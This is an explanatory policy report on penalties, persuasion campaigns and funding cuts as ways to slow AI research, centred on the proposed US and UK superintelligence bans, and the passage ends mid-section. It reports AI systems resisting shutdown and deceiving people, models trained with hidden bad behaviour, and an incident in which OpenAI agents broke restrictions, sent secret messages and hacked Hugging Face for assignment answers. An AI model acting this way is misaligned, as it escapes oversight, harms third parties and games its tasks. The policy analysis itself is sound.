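# Penalties, public-opinion campaigns and funding cuts as government tools to slow AI research, and what they cost in lost benefits

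## The three tools and what they are meant to do

A government that wants to slow a line of scientific research can punish the people who do it, pay to turn the public against it, or stop funding it. All three tools have been used outside the current debate about artificial intelligence (AI). For example, the United States limited federal funding for stem-cell research in 2001, and Britain cut public funding for AI in 1973. In 2026, lawmakers in both countries backed bills to ban artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) attributes the bills, which have not become law, to growing fear that AI systems will escape human control.

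That fear is the main reason anyone wants to slow AI down. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) lays out the argument as it applies to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains. People might lose control gradually, by handing over more and more decisions to machines that make them better and more cheaply, until the decisions are hard to take back. Or they might lose it quickly, if AI systems began to improve their own software faster than anyone could react. In either case, even a powerful system that was indifferent to people rather than hostile would have reason to grab resources and resist shutdown, because extra resources and continued operation are useful for nearly any goal. Some of the writers surveyed in the paper reject this argument because they think a machine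 would have no particular motive to act against humans, or that no known algorithm can improve itself without limit.

The main reason not to slow AI research is the benefits it could produce. Sotala and Yampolskiy imagine a scientist with two possible cures for cancer who asks an AGI which to pursue first, and so reaches the better one sooner. They also cite the economist Robin Hanson, who suggested that AGI might let the economy double in months rather than years. The same ability is often both useful and dangerous. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Mapping AI Policy* that a model able to discuss virology in detail could help someone make a weapon or speed up work on a vaccine. Supporters of a ban don't generally deny the potential benefits. Alex Sobel, the MP behind the British bill, acknowledged in UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*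 (2026) that AI "has the potential to provide great benefits to society".

### What there is to slow

Research finds new methods, development uses them to build a particular system, and deployment makes the system available to users. A tool can affect one of these stages without affecting the others. A company that needs government approval to release a model can still train it and study it in-house. A cut to university grants delays new methods but doesn't stop products already on sale. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected that rules on AI applications would probably not extend to basic research.

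Patients benefit from a medical AI only once somebody deploys it, whereas a system that could escape its developers' control might do so before release. A rule that covers only deployment can therefore give up benefits immediately and leave much of the danger in place. Restricting research addresses the danger more directly, but it is imprecise because nobody knows in advance what a given result will lead to. Countries gave up biological weapons without giving up vaccines, but the sociologist James Hughes, one of the critics in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, doubted that AGI research has a similar line between dangerous and beneficial work.

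AI research needs people, money, computing power and ideas. *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021) reviews ten levers available to the US government under existing law, most of which act on one of these inputs: grants and foreign-investment rules on money, visas on people, export controls on chips, and secrecy orders and prepublication screening on ideas. The paper focuses on national security, so most of the restrictive levers are meant to keep technology from rivals rather than slow it everywhere. Of the three tools in this report, penalties act on people and the firms that employ them, funding cuts act on money, and public-opinion campaigns act on people first and then, through voters and investors, on money. Ideas are the hardest input to restrict because AI researchers publish new results online almost immediately, and fines and budget cuts cannot make a published method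 secret again.

### Penalties

A research penalty is a fine, a prison term, a dissolution order (which closes a company down) or a loss of grant eligibility that a government imposes for doing forbidden research. The point is to make people decide against doing the work in the first place. Economists since Gary Becker in 1968 have treated that decision as a comparison of costs and gains, and the cost side has a simple form:

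expected penalty = probability of punishment × size of punishment

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company expects to earn $50 million from a forbidden project. The fine is $200 million, and regulators have a 10 percent chance of discovering the project and winning in court. The expected penalty is then $20 million, so the company goes ahead. In theory, the government could deter the company equally well by raising the fine above $500 million or by raising the chance of punishment above 25 percent.

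The criminologist Nagin, in *Deterrence*, reviewed the evidence from ordinary crime and concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters far better than the severity of the punishment. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two serious convictions faced 25 years or more for a third. Their arrest rates were about 20 percent lower than those of a comparable group with one, but the extra imprisonment probably cost more than the crime it prevented would have. Longer sentences for gun offences in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect on gun homicide. In Florida, offending barely changed at the age of 18, when people move to the adult courts and face much harsher sentences. The striking success was a randomised trial on unpaid court fines, in which the near-certain prospect of even a short spell in jail got people to pay. Nagin thinks that moving from no punishment to a short,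 likely one has a large deterrent effect, and that adding years to an already long sentence has little or none.

If that holds for AI, the budget for inspectors would be a better guide to the US bill's likely effect than its maximum penalty of 20 years, reported in Cappelletti (2026), *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Curl and Rozenshtein draw the same lesson and suggest that investment in monitoring may be worth more than higher statutory penalties. This is an extrapolation, because Nagin's studies are about gun crime and unpaid fines, and highly paid software engineers are in a different position. If anything, the threat should work better on the engineers. Nagin notes that an arrest has its own consequences, such as the censure of friends and family and the loss of a career, and that these may be far worse than the formal sentence.

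Courts need an identifiable defendant within their jurisdiction, so the probability of punishment is close to zero for a laboratory abroad or an anonymous developer. Because the formula multiplies that probability by the sentence, the expected penalty stays close to zero even when the sentence is severe.

### Campaigns

A public-opinion campaign is an organised, paid effort to change what people believe about a technology. This report deals mainly with campaigns run by governments. To slow research, a campaign has to reach people, change what they believe and lead them to act on the new belief. Voters might press their representatives for restrictions, or put up with restrictions they would otherwise have resisted. Researchers might choose another field or refuse a project. Investors might expect tighter rules and weaker sales and put their money elsewhere.

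A public-opinion campaign loses people at each step. To use invented figures again, if advertisements reach 60 percent of adults and change the minds of a tenth of those, and one in twenty of the converts acts, then 0.3 percent of adults have acted, which won't change the result of many elections. A campaign aimed at the much smaller group who build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, needs far fewer converts.

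There is some reason to think researchers' beliefs matter. Employees at Google and other AI companies protested against Pentagon contracts in 2018 and 2019, and Fischer and colleagues expected this to make it harder for the military to steer AI projects. Cappelletti reported that staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed the US superintelligence ban in 2026. No government campaign produced either of these actions, so they show that researchers can act on their beliefs but leave open whether officials can change those beliefs. Sotala and Yampolskiy, writing about instilling values in people, observed that large-scale social engineering often meets widespread resistance, even in dictatorships.

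They also gave a reason to combine persuasion with punishment. Developers who privately think the fears are overblown may follow only the letter of a rule, and the rule may then fail. But persuasion is hard to limit to particular kinds of AI. A government that convinces people AI is dangerous can't easily keep them from also fearing the AI that reads X-rays.

### Funding withdrawal

Funding withdrawal is a government's decision to stop or limit public money for a line of research that stays legal. Nobody goes to prison and nobody needs to investigate anything. The catch is that public money has to matter to the work. The government must be paying for a good part of it, and other funders must not fill the gap. As a rough rule:

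fall in research = public share of funding × portion of the lost money that nobody replaces

If a government pays for 40 percent of a field and withdraws all of it, and charities and companies replace half, the field shrinks by about 20 percent. If the government pays for only 5 percent, the field shrinks by at most 5 percent, and Fischer and colleagues noted that technology companies, not government programmes, lead frontier AI work. This calculation is too simple because it counts every dollar alike. Public grants support graduate students whom companies later hire, so a cut could slow research years later at companies the government never funded.

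A government that stops funding AI research also gives up influence over it, though how much depends on the agency. The US National Science Foundation leaves its grantees fully responsible for how they run a project, but managers at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research funder, review milestones and help set the technical direction. Fischer and colleagues list insight into what AI projects are doing as one motive for funding them, and a government worried about dangerous research has particular reason to want that insight.

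Governments can also limit chips and data centres, which restricts computing power and takes advantage of how few companies supply it.

### Review boards

Sotala and Yampolskiy trace the idea of stopping machine intelligence to the nineteenth-century novelist Samuel Butler, who called for "war to the death" against machines. The more practical proposals in their survey centre on review boards. Yampolskiy had earlier suggested boards like those that vet medical and social-science studies at universities. They would examine research that might lead to AGI and respond with anything from supervision and funding limits to a partial or complete ban, while encouraging work on safety. The judge Richard Posner wanted a US federal board that would make a project illegal if it ruled against it. Another proposal was a treaty requiring states to regulate research, or even prohibit it for a time, once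 a body of experts agreed there was a reasonable level of concern.

Sotala and Yampolskiy favoured regulation in general, mostly because they considered an arms race to build AGI one of the worst possible outcomes. They rejected giving up all AGI research, since they could find no general, multi-use technology that the world had abandoned for good. They also thought regulation unlikely in the near future, because mainstream academics did not then regard AGI as a serious threat.

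Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, worked out where such a board would fit. Their model is a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use for nuclear plants to show which combinations of events lead to an accident. Six conditions must all hold for a catastrophe:

- superintelligence through self-improvement is possible;
- somebody builds a "seed AI" that can start the process;
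- attempts to contain it fail;
- human attempts to give it safe goals fail;
- it does not arrive at safe goals by itself;
- nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

Blocking any one of the steps toward catastrophe would prevent it. Review boards would act mainly while the seed AI is being built, when they could disallow a project, shift funds from riskier to safer work, set guidelines for publication, or require containment. Barrett and Baum cite as a precedent the US health department's review of risky biomedical research, which helps determine whether the department funds a study and what precautions the study must take.

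Barrett and Baum acknowledged that a board could find it difficult to judge how risky a project is. It may have no authority over research in other countries unless a treaty grants it, and it could miss a project that operates in secret. Sotala and Yampolskiy had raised the same problems in more detail. They wrote that attempts to define where ordinary AI ends and AGI begins had failed, and that AGI needs much less infrastructure than a nuclear weapon and is easier to hide, though cutting-edge work tends to require investments big enough to notice. They also noted that restraint in one country might give its rivals a reason to go faster. Barrett and Baum put no probabilities on their tree, so it shows where a board could intervene but not how much intervening would improve safety.

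### The ledger

To judge any of these tools one has to set what it prevents against what it costs:

net value of a restraint = risk removed − benefits lost or delayed − cost of enforcement

The risk removed is the fall in the probability of a disaster multiplied by how bad the disaster would be. Displacement, the movement of restrained research to another country, funder or organisation, reduces this benefit. If a ban stops 100 projects and 60 start again abroad, only 40 have ended, and the other 60 may now have a laxer regulator. A slowdown could even increase the risk. Barrett and Baum note that building a seed AI later gives people more time to make it safe, but that building it earlier, on weaker hardware, could make its self-improvement slower and easier to contain. People who favour a slowdown assume that the extra time is worth more than the advantage of weaker hardware.

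A forgone benefit is a gain from the research that comes late or never comes. Delay is a much smaller loss. If a vaccine arrives three years late, people suffer three years of avoidable illness but still get the vaccine's later benefits. Displacement of research to other countries also reduces the loss, because a drug discovered abroad still works at home.

Durlauf and Nagin separate the cost of imprisoning offenders from the cost of the policing needed to reach a given chance of catching them. If the threat of punishment deterred everyone, the government would pay only for the policing. For AI, that might include a good deal of surveillance, which Sotala and Yampolskiy considered ethically problematic even where it would work. A public-opinion campaign costs whatever the government spends on it. Withdrawing funds costs almost nothing to enforce and saves the grant money.

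Much of the disagreement about slowing AI is over how much it would reduce the risk of human extinction. If we count only the roughly eight billion people now alive, a policy that cut that risk by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million lives in expectation, and only an enormous loss of medical progress would outweigh that. If the true reduction is a hundredth as large, the expected saving is 80,000 lives, which a modest delay to a few good drugs could outweigh.

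## Prison terms and fines in the US and UK superintelligence bills

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a US bill that would set prison terms of up to 20 years for building forbidden AI. Its sponsors are Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They announced it with a short summary on 3 September 2026, when the full text wasn't out yet (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*), and published the text on 23 September. The bill is now numbered S. 5493 in the Senate.

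The bill is not law and probably won't become law in this form. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. That Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Schlangen, 2026) reported that Casar called in November for a smaller follow-up, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. Casar thought some Republicans might support it. Asked how such a ban would work, Casar referred to the September bill.

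### What the US bill would forbid

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, defined ASI in two ways. A system counts if its abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. It also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government. The first definition seems to be narrower in the full text, which requires a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to The Next Web's *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (2026).

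The bill also bans systems that fall short of ASI but have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Schlangen counted six listed traits, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying one's own functions. A single trait is enough for the ban to apply, and it covers anyone who develops, possesses, funds or deploys such a system, even if they only use it in-house.

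Separately, the bill would pause work on "advanced AI", which according to The Next Web means any system trained with 10^25 or more operations. A modern AI chip might do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so a company with 10,000 of them would reach the threshold in about a month. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, probably took around twice that much computing, so the pause would cover models of a size the industry reached more than three years ago. Over time, more models with the same capabilities would fall below the threshold, because better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given capability, a trend called algorithmic progress. If better methods halve that requirement every year, then in three years a model trained with about 1.25 × 10^24 operations will do what takes 10^25 today, and the pause won't apply to it.

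The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. It has no fixed end date, so its length would depend on people who may have reasons to hurry or stall. The Department of Homeland Security opened about two months after Congress created it in November 2002, but it absorbed 22 existing agencies. An AI department would have to hire many of its experts from the companies it regulates and write rules on questions those companies haven't settled themselves.

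After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release. The department would also monitor models throughout their life cycle, oversee the removal of dangerous abilities such as ignoring a shutdown command, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found.

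### The penalties

People who violate the bans or the pause, or try to, could get up to 20 years in prison. Companies face dissolution, which Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. US law is, if anything, harsher on nuclear weapons, since the Atomic Energy Act sets a minimum of 25 years for making one without authority.

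For a large company, dissolution is probably the bigger threat. If a company is worth $500 billion and dissolution would wipe out all of it, a 1 percent chance of dissolution is an expected loss of $5 billion. The chance of getting caught is also fairly high, since a training run on 10,000 chips takes a large data centre with a large electricity bill, and only a handful of American companies do such runs. This works in the bill's favour, because Nagin found that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment.

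The penalties would deter small groups less. Someone who downloads a published model and modifies it on a few rented chips is hard to find and has no $500 billion company to lose. And if a company is dissolved, its staff keep their knowledge and could continue the work in other jobs, including abroad.

### Whether it covers models already on sale

The wording in the September summary would arguably have covered a model released the same day. On 3 September OpenAI released Astra, and Axios reported that Greg Brockman, the company's president, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. AGI, or AI that at least matches people across many domains, is close to Sanders and Casar's "match or exceed" across "a broad range". A prosecutor could have cited Brockman's remark to a jury, although company presidents tend to talk up their products.

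The full text's "most domains or tasks" is harder to meet, and how much harder depends on which humans the model is compared with. On a hypothetical list of 100 cognitive tasks, a model might beat the average adult on 90, the average professional on 60 and the world's best performer on 15. It would count as superintelligent compared with the average adult or professional, but fall far short compared with the best. The model's score also depends on how the list divides tasks. Counting translation into each of fifty languages separately would raise it, while splitting running a business or raising a child into several tasks would lower it.

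Probably no model on sale in late 2026 could disempower humanity, though nobody can test that directly. "Undermining" a government is a lower threshold, since people have done it by distributing leaflets.

The bill most clearly covers current products through its list of forbidden precursor traits. Schlangen, who opposes the bill, cites the sponsors' own press release, which described today's models as able to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and that most of the speed-up came from using AI in research and development. The bill forbids automating research as well as greatly accelerating it, so a system that automates research would be illegal even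 though a doubling may not count as "greatly" accelerating it.

Other traits are even broader. Taken literally, "the capacity to deceive humans" covers any program that plays poker well, since good poker involves bluffing. Because the ban also covers possession, a hospital that keeps a capable model on its own servers to read medical records might be breaking the law along with the company that built it.

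The sponsors describe the bill differently. Casar told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems, and the department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, which suggests that companies could remove the forbidden traits and keep the rest. That would be reasonable if removal worked reliably, but it doesn't yet. It is also unclear how a company could remove a model's ability to hack without damaging its ability to program, since both involve finding flaws in software.

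So on the published wording, current models probably fall outside the definition of ASI and probably fall inside the ban on precursors.

### How a vague crime deters lawful work

AI research would slow down under a criminal law if nobody could tell which work it banned. Most people would likewise drive very slowly on a road with no posted speed limit and a 20-year sentence for speeding.

A scientist might plan a project that she believes is legal, but see a 2 percent chance that a prosecutor and jury would disagree and that she would serve ten years in prison. Her expected penalty would be 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. She would gain perhaps a paper and a slightly better chance of promotion, so she would drop the project. If it was a better way to find drugs, nearly all of the benefit would have gone to patients, who have no say in her decision. Vague crimes therefore do more harm than they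 appear to, because the researcher bears all of the legal risk and receives little of the benefit.

The problem gets worse because, as Schlangen notes, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Under US criminal law, a person is usually reckless if they know of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and go ahead anyway. AI developers often don't know what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. A developer who trains a larger model after reading that earlier ones deceived their testers arguably knows of the risk that it will do the same.

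Including recklessness makes sense, though, because hardly anyone who lost control of an AI system would have meant to. A law that banned only intentionally building an uncontrollable system would fail to cover nearly everyone it was written for.

The precursor ban would also hinder safety research. To test whether a safety technique removes deceptive behaviour, researchers need a model that behaves deceptively. In 2024, for example, Anthropic researchers trained models to have hidden bad behaviour and found that standard safety training often failed to remove it. Building such a model or funding the work could be a crime under the ban. An exemption for approved safety research would solve this, but companies could then try to avoid the ban by labelling their other work as safety research.

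Supporters of the ban can argue that some over-deterrence is worthwhile. If crossing a line might kill everyone and nobody knows quite where it is, researchers should stay well back from it. That argument seems right for the largest training runs but much less convincing for the poker program, because nothing terrible would happen if the law didn't cover it. The charter system would help large companies, which could ask the department before starting, but would do little for a university laboratory that can't afford the lawyers.

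### What the US Constitution would require

The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process requires a criminal law to be clear enough for ordinary people to know what it forbids and for police and prosecutors to apply it consistently. Courts can strike down a law that is too vague, and they are stricter when the penalty is prison or the law affects speech.

The closest precedent may be *Johnson v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2015. A federal statute gave longer sentences to people with three earlier violent felonies. The statute listed burglary, arson and extortion, and added a catch-all for crimes that present "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The Court struck down the catch-all because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how risky it was. A ban on any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence raises a similar difficulty,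 because judges would have to imagine a machine that nobody has built and guess which of today's traits lead to it.

The government would have decent replies. In *Johnson* the Court also said that a jury may judge how risky a person's actual conduct was, as juries do in any recklessness trial. A judge could strike the general phrase and keep the listed traits. The new department could also publish tests, so that companies would know which scores meant a model had a forbidden ability. The computing threshold would be easy to defend, since a company can count its operations.

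The First Amendment makes it harder to punish the parts of research that consist of writing and talking. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that a mathematician's encryption code was protected speech and that the government could not require a licence to publish it. The court withdrew that ruling when it later agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules. Another appeals court, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. Under that approach, a restriction must serve a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and must not limit much more speech than necessary.

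A ban on training very large models would probably survive constitutional review. Running 10,000 chips for a month is more like operating a factory than writing an article, and preventing a catastrophe is about as substantial an interest as a government can have. A ban on publishing a new training method would face far tougher review, especially if papers needed a government licence before publication. The bill could therefore constitutionally place substantial limits on American data centres, but it could do little to stop Americans from publishing ideas, which laboratories in other countries could still read and use.

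### The Sobel bill in Britain

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. It would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems" (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP ten minutes to argue for a new law. Such bills often have only a title at that stage, and their clauses follow shortly before the next debate. The argument in Britain that September was therefore mostly about whether to have a ban rather than the prison terms for breaking it.

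Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, in a letter published by the campaign group ControlAI. The signatories came from the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties, among others, and included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They also asked Burnham to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement, starting with "a coalition of the willing". The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

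That refusal matters more than the number of signatures, because a backbench bill that the government opposes does not normally become law. The bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, was set for Friday 13 November. On those Fridays the Commons takes backbenchers' bills in a fixed order, and Ten Minute Rule bills are usually well down the list. If debating time runs out before a bill's turn comes, a single MP can block it by calling "object", and government whips often make sure someone does. A bill that passes second reading still needs a committee stage, two further stages in the Commons and the agreement of the House of Lords.

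Britain's position also differs from that of the United States because most of the largest AI companies are American. A British ban would apply to Google DeepMind's London laboratories, but Google could move the work to California. The signatories seem to value the bill more as an example for a treaty than as a way to stop research in Britain.

### Fines already on the books

Several AI laws already carry penalties, but none of them resembles the Sanders bill. The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all fine companies, mainly for how they sell AI or what they fail to disclose about it.

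| Law | Status in December 2026 | Maximum fine | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, prohibited uses | In force | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Selling or using AI for banned purposes, such as social scoring |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force, with fines available since August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Failing in duties such as documentation, risk assessment and incident reporting |
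| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Failing to publish a safety framework, follow it or report a serious incident; false statements |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, takes effect in January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Failing to file required documents or incident reports; false statements |

The European fines are large because they rise with a company's turnover. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, a 3 percent fine is €600 million. California's $1 million fine would be about 0.005 percent of the same company's revenue, too little to make it abandon a profitable research programme. The fine may still do some good, since a company that breaks a published safety promise also has to explain itself to customers and the press.

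The EU Act exempts AI systems and models that are developed and used solely for scientific research, so a laboratory could study even a very powerful model for that purpose without owing a fine under the Act. It also exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on the market, except for trials on the public in real-world conditions. The Act uses the same 10^25 figure as the Sanders bill, but as the point at which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". A company that crosses this threshold has extra safety duties under the Act, whereas the Sanders bill would require it to stop.

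California's law requires the largest developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, but it does not forbid them to build or use those models. New York's law is broadly similar. Both states set their threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the Sanders bill's.

These laws do little about a system that escapes before release. They also block far fewer benefits, because a company that reports truthfully and files the required paperwork can research whatever it likes.

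### Lost benefits and the advantage to China

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, called the Sanders bill "a profound mistake". Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He considers these benefits already tangible and many of the worst dangers speculative, so he thinks safety research should continue alongside development. He also argued that China would keep developing AI even if the United States stopped, so a ban would give China the lead without removing the risk.

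The sponsors say they want AI's benefits too. Casar spoke of AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs" and said that the bill leaves many systems alone. This is at best a partial answer, because the pause would stop new models above a threshold that GPT-4 probably passed in 2023, and the precursor ban could reach some models that medical researchers already use. A delay would cause some loss of life and money, and a later section discusses how much.

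The sponsors have better evidence for their claim that the danger is no longer speculative. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes how more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Axios adds that the agents were taking part in a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. The incident is real evidence that developers can lose control of current systems for a while, but weaker evidence that a more capable system would cause a catastrophe, which the bill's penalties assume.

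The sponsors also don't trust the companies to stop by themselves. OpenAI and Meta have promised to halt development if their systems become too capable for them to operate safely, and Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023. According to the press release, none of the three has taken meaningful steps to back this up. Casar told reporters that letting an industry choose its own level of risk "is not how this works in any other industry". Some people inside the companies agree, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said in support of the bill that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games."

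The strength of the China objection depends on how far behind China is when a pause begins. Castro gave no figure, so I assume a three-month gap for illustration.

Suppose that the United States pauses completely and China doesn't. Then, in months of progress at the old pace:

Chinese lead after the pause = length of the pause × China's relative speed − 3

Here a relative speed of 1 means that Chinese laboratories keep advancing as fast as the frontier did before the pause. At that speed, they would be nine months ahead after a 12-month pause. At half that speed, they would catch up after six months and finish three months ahead. At a quarter of that speed, they would catch up only at the end of the pause.

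Chinese developers might well slow down if American companies paused, because they learn from American papers and products, and reproducing an advance is easier than making it first. US export controls also limit their supply of advanced chips, and the bill would direct the government to use such controls against superintelligence anywhere. The American lead may also be longer than three months, since American companies may have better models in-house than the ones they sell, though Chinese companies may have better unreleased models too. If the lead were nine months, Chinese laboratories working at full speed through a 12-month American pause would end it only three months ahead.

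If the gap is only three months, Castro is right that the United States could lose its lead by pausing alone for a year, though a lead that short isn't much to protect. Roll Call reported that President Trump told the United Nations in September that the country was ahead of China "by a lot". If so, it could pause for longer before China caught up. Either way, Castro goes too far in claiming that a ban would do "nothing" about the underlying risk. Under the assumptions above, if American laboratories paused until Chinese ones caught up, the world would gain between three months and a year to work on safety. Whether that is worth losing the lead depends mostly on how likely one thinks the leader is to lose control of its AI.

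The sponsors' main reply is that they don't want the United States to stop alone. Their bill would require the new department to work with the State Department toward international agreements to ban superintelligence, and Sanders urged Trump to raise such a ban with China's president, Xi Jinping. In Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, a broadcast clip, Casar compared these agreements to Cold War agreements, which the United States reached with a rival it trusted no more than it trusts China today. Those treaties depended on each side being able to check the other's compliance, and a draft treaty on AI research tries to provide for such checks.

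But the domestic pause would start as soon as the bill became law, without waiting for a treaty. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory pause without an agreement abroad. The bill could meet that objection by delaying the pause until China accepts a similar one. This would protect the American lead, but it would also let China decide whether the United States ever pauses.

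## Criminal and funding penalties that scientists have faced

No government has yet jailed anyone for AI research, so the evidence on what penalties do to scientists comes from biology. China imprisoned the researcher He Jiankui for editing the genes of human embryos that became children. The United States has twice stopped paying for experiments that might make viruses or other microbes more dangerous, and it now threatens violators with the loss of federal grants.

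### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui was a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had altered when they were embryos, using CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. He wanted to make the girls resistant to HIV by disabling a gene called CCR5. A third edited child was born later.

A Chinese national guideline on assisted reproduction already banned altering the genes of human eggs, sperm or embryos for reproduction, according to *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*. But *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs* notes that this kind of ministerial guidance was less directly enforceable than the regulations China issued in mid-2019.

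Investigators in Guangdong province concluded that He Jiankui had deliberately evaded supervision. *Making sense of it all* quotes their findings that he organised a secret team from June 2016, forged ethics papers and recruited eight couples. China did not allow people with HIV to use assisted reproduction, so the team had others take the blood tests in their place.

A reporter at *MIT Technology Review*, not an inspector, discovered the project in a public registry of clinical trials. He Jiankui, who had already been preparing to publicise the births, posted videos about them on YouTube.

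In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019). The charge was practising medicine without a licence, since China had no specific law against making gene-edited babies. His colleague Zhang Renli got two years in prison and another colleague, Qin Jinzhou, got a suspended sentence of 18 months, according to Asia Times. Chinese authorities also barred the defendants for life from applying for state research money. The maximum prison term for similar conduct would have been 10 years in Britain and 20 in France.

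In March 2021 China filled this gap by making it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal, punishable by up to seven years in prison in serious cases. The clause is clear because it names a physical act. Proving that somebody put an embryo into a womb is much easier than proving that a trait "could lead to" superintelligence. Scientists may still edit embryos in a dish, so the clause is closer to a ban on deployment than a ban on research.

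Other work on gene editing continued. Regulators in Britain and the United States approved the first CRISPR treatment, for inherited blood disorders, in late 2023. It edits a patient's own blood cells, and their children don't inherit the change. The benefits lost to the ban on edited babies are probably small for now, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can screen their embryos instead. He Jiankui was out of prison by April 2022 and soon opened a new laboratory in Beijing. The penalties haven't ended interest in embryo editing. In 2025 a San Francisco start-up called Preventive raised $30 million to study whether it can be made safe.

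### What one conviction can show about deterrence

Nobody else seems to have produced a gene-edited baby since, and it is tempting to credit the prison sentence. But such births were very rare before anyone was punished. CRISPR first worked in human cells around the start of 2013, so it took about six years for one scientist to try this. Suppose that the sentence deterred no one and that new cases kept arising at random, at an average of one every six years. The chance of seeing none in the next eight years would be

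e^(−8/6) ≈ 0.26

or about one in four. Eight quiet years are therefore only weak evidence that the sentence worked. They are somewhat better evidence than the formula suggests, because the technique has become easier to use and the rate should have gone up. On the other hand, a birth that the parents and doctors kept secret wouldn't be counted.

Denis Rebrikov, a Russian scientist, is the closest thing to a second case. He told *Nature* in June 2019 that he intended to implant embryos with the same gene edited. By then He Jiankui had lost his job and most of his reputation, but no court had sentenced him. His public disgrace evidently did not deter Rebrikov. Rebrikov later turned to inherited deafness and said he would not go ahead without permission from Russian regulators, which he did not get. The licensing rule may have mattered more than any threat of prison.

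He Jiankui's motives also make the case a poor guide to AI. He wanted credit for the births, so he was going to reveal himself, and his chance of being caught was close to 100 percent. He went ahead anyway, so he presumably expected little punishment, or even praise. An AI company, by contrast, could profit from using a forbidden model internally without telling anyone.

### The 2014 funding pause

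Gain-of-function research here means experiments that may make a virus or other microbe more harmful or better at spreading. The dispute over it began in 2011, when researchers in the Netherlands and Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. The researchers wanted to learn which genetic changes health officials should look for in wild viruses. Critics feared that an altered virus would escape, or that someone would copy the method.

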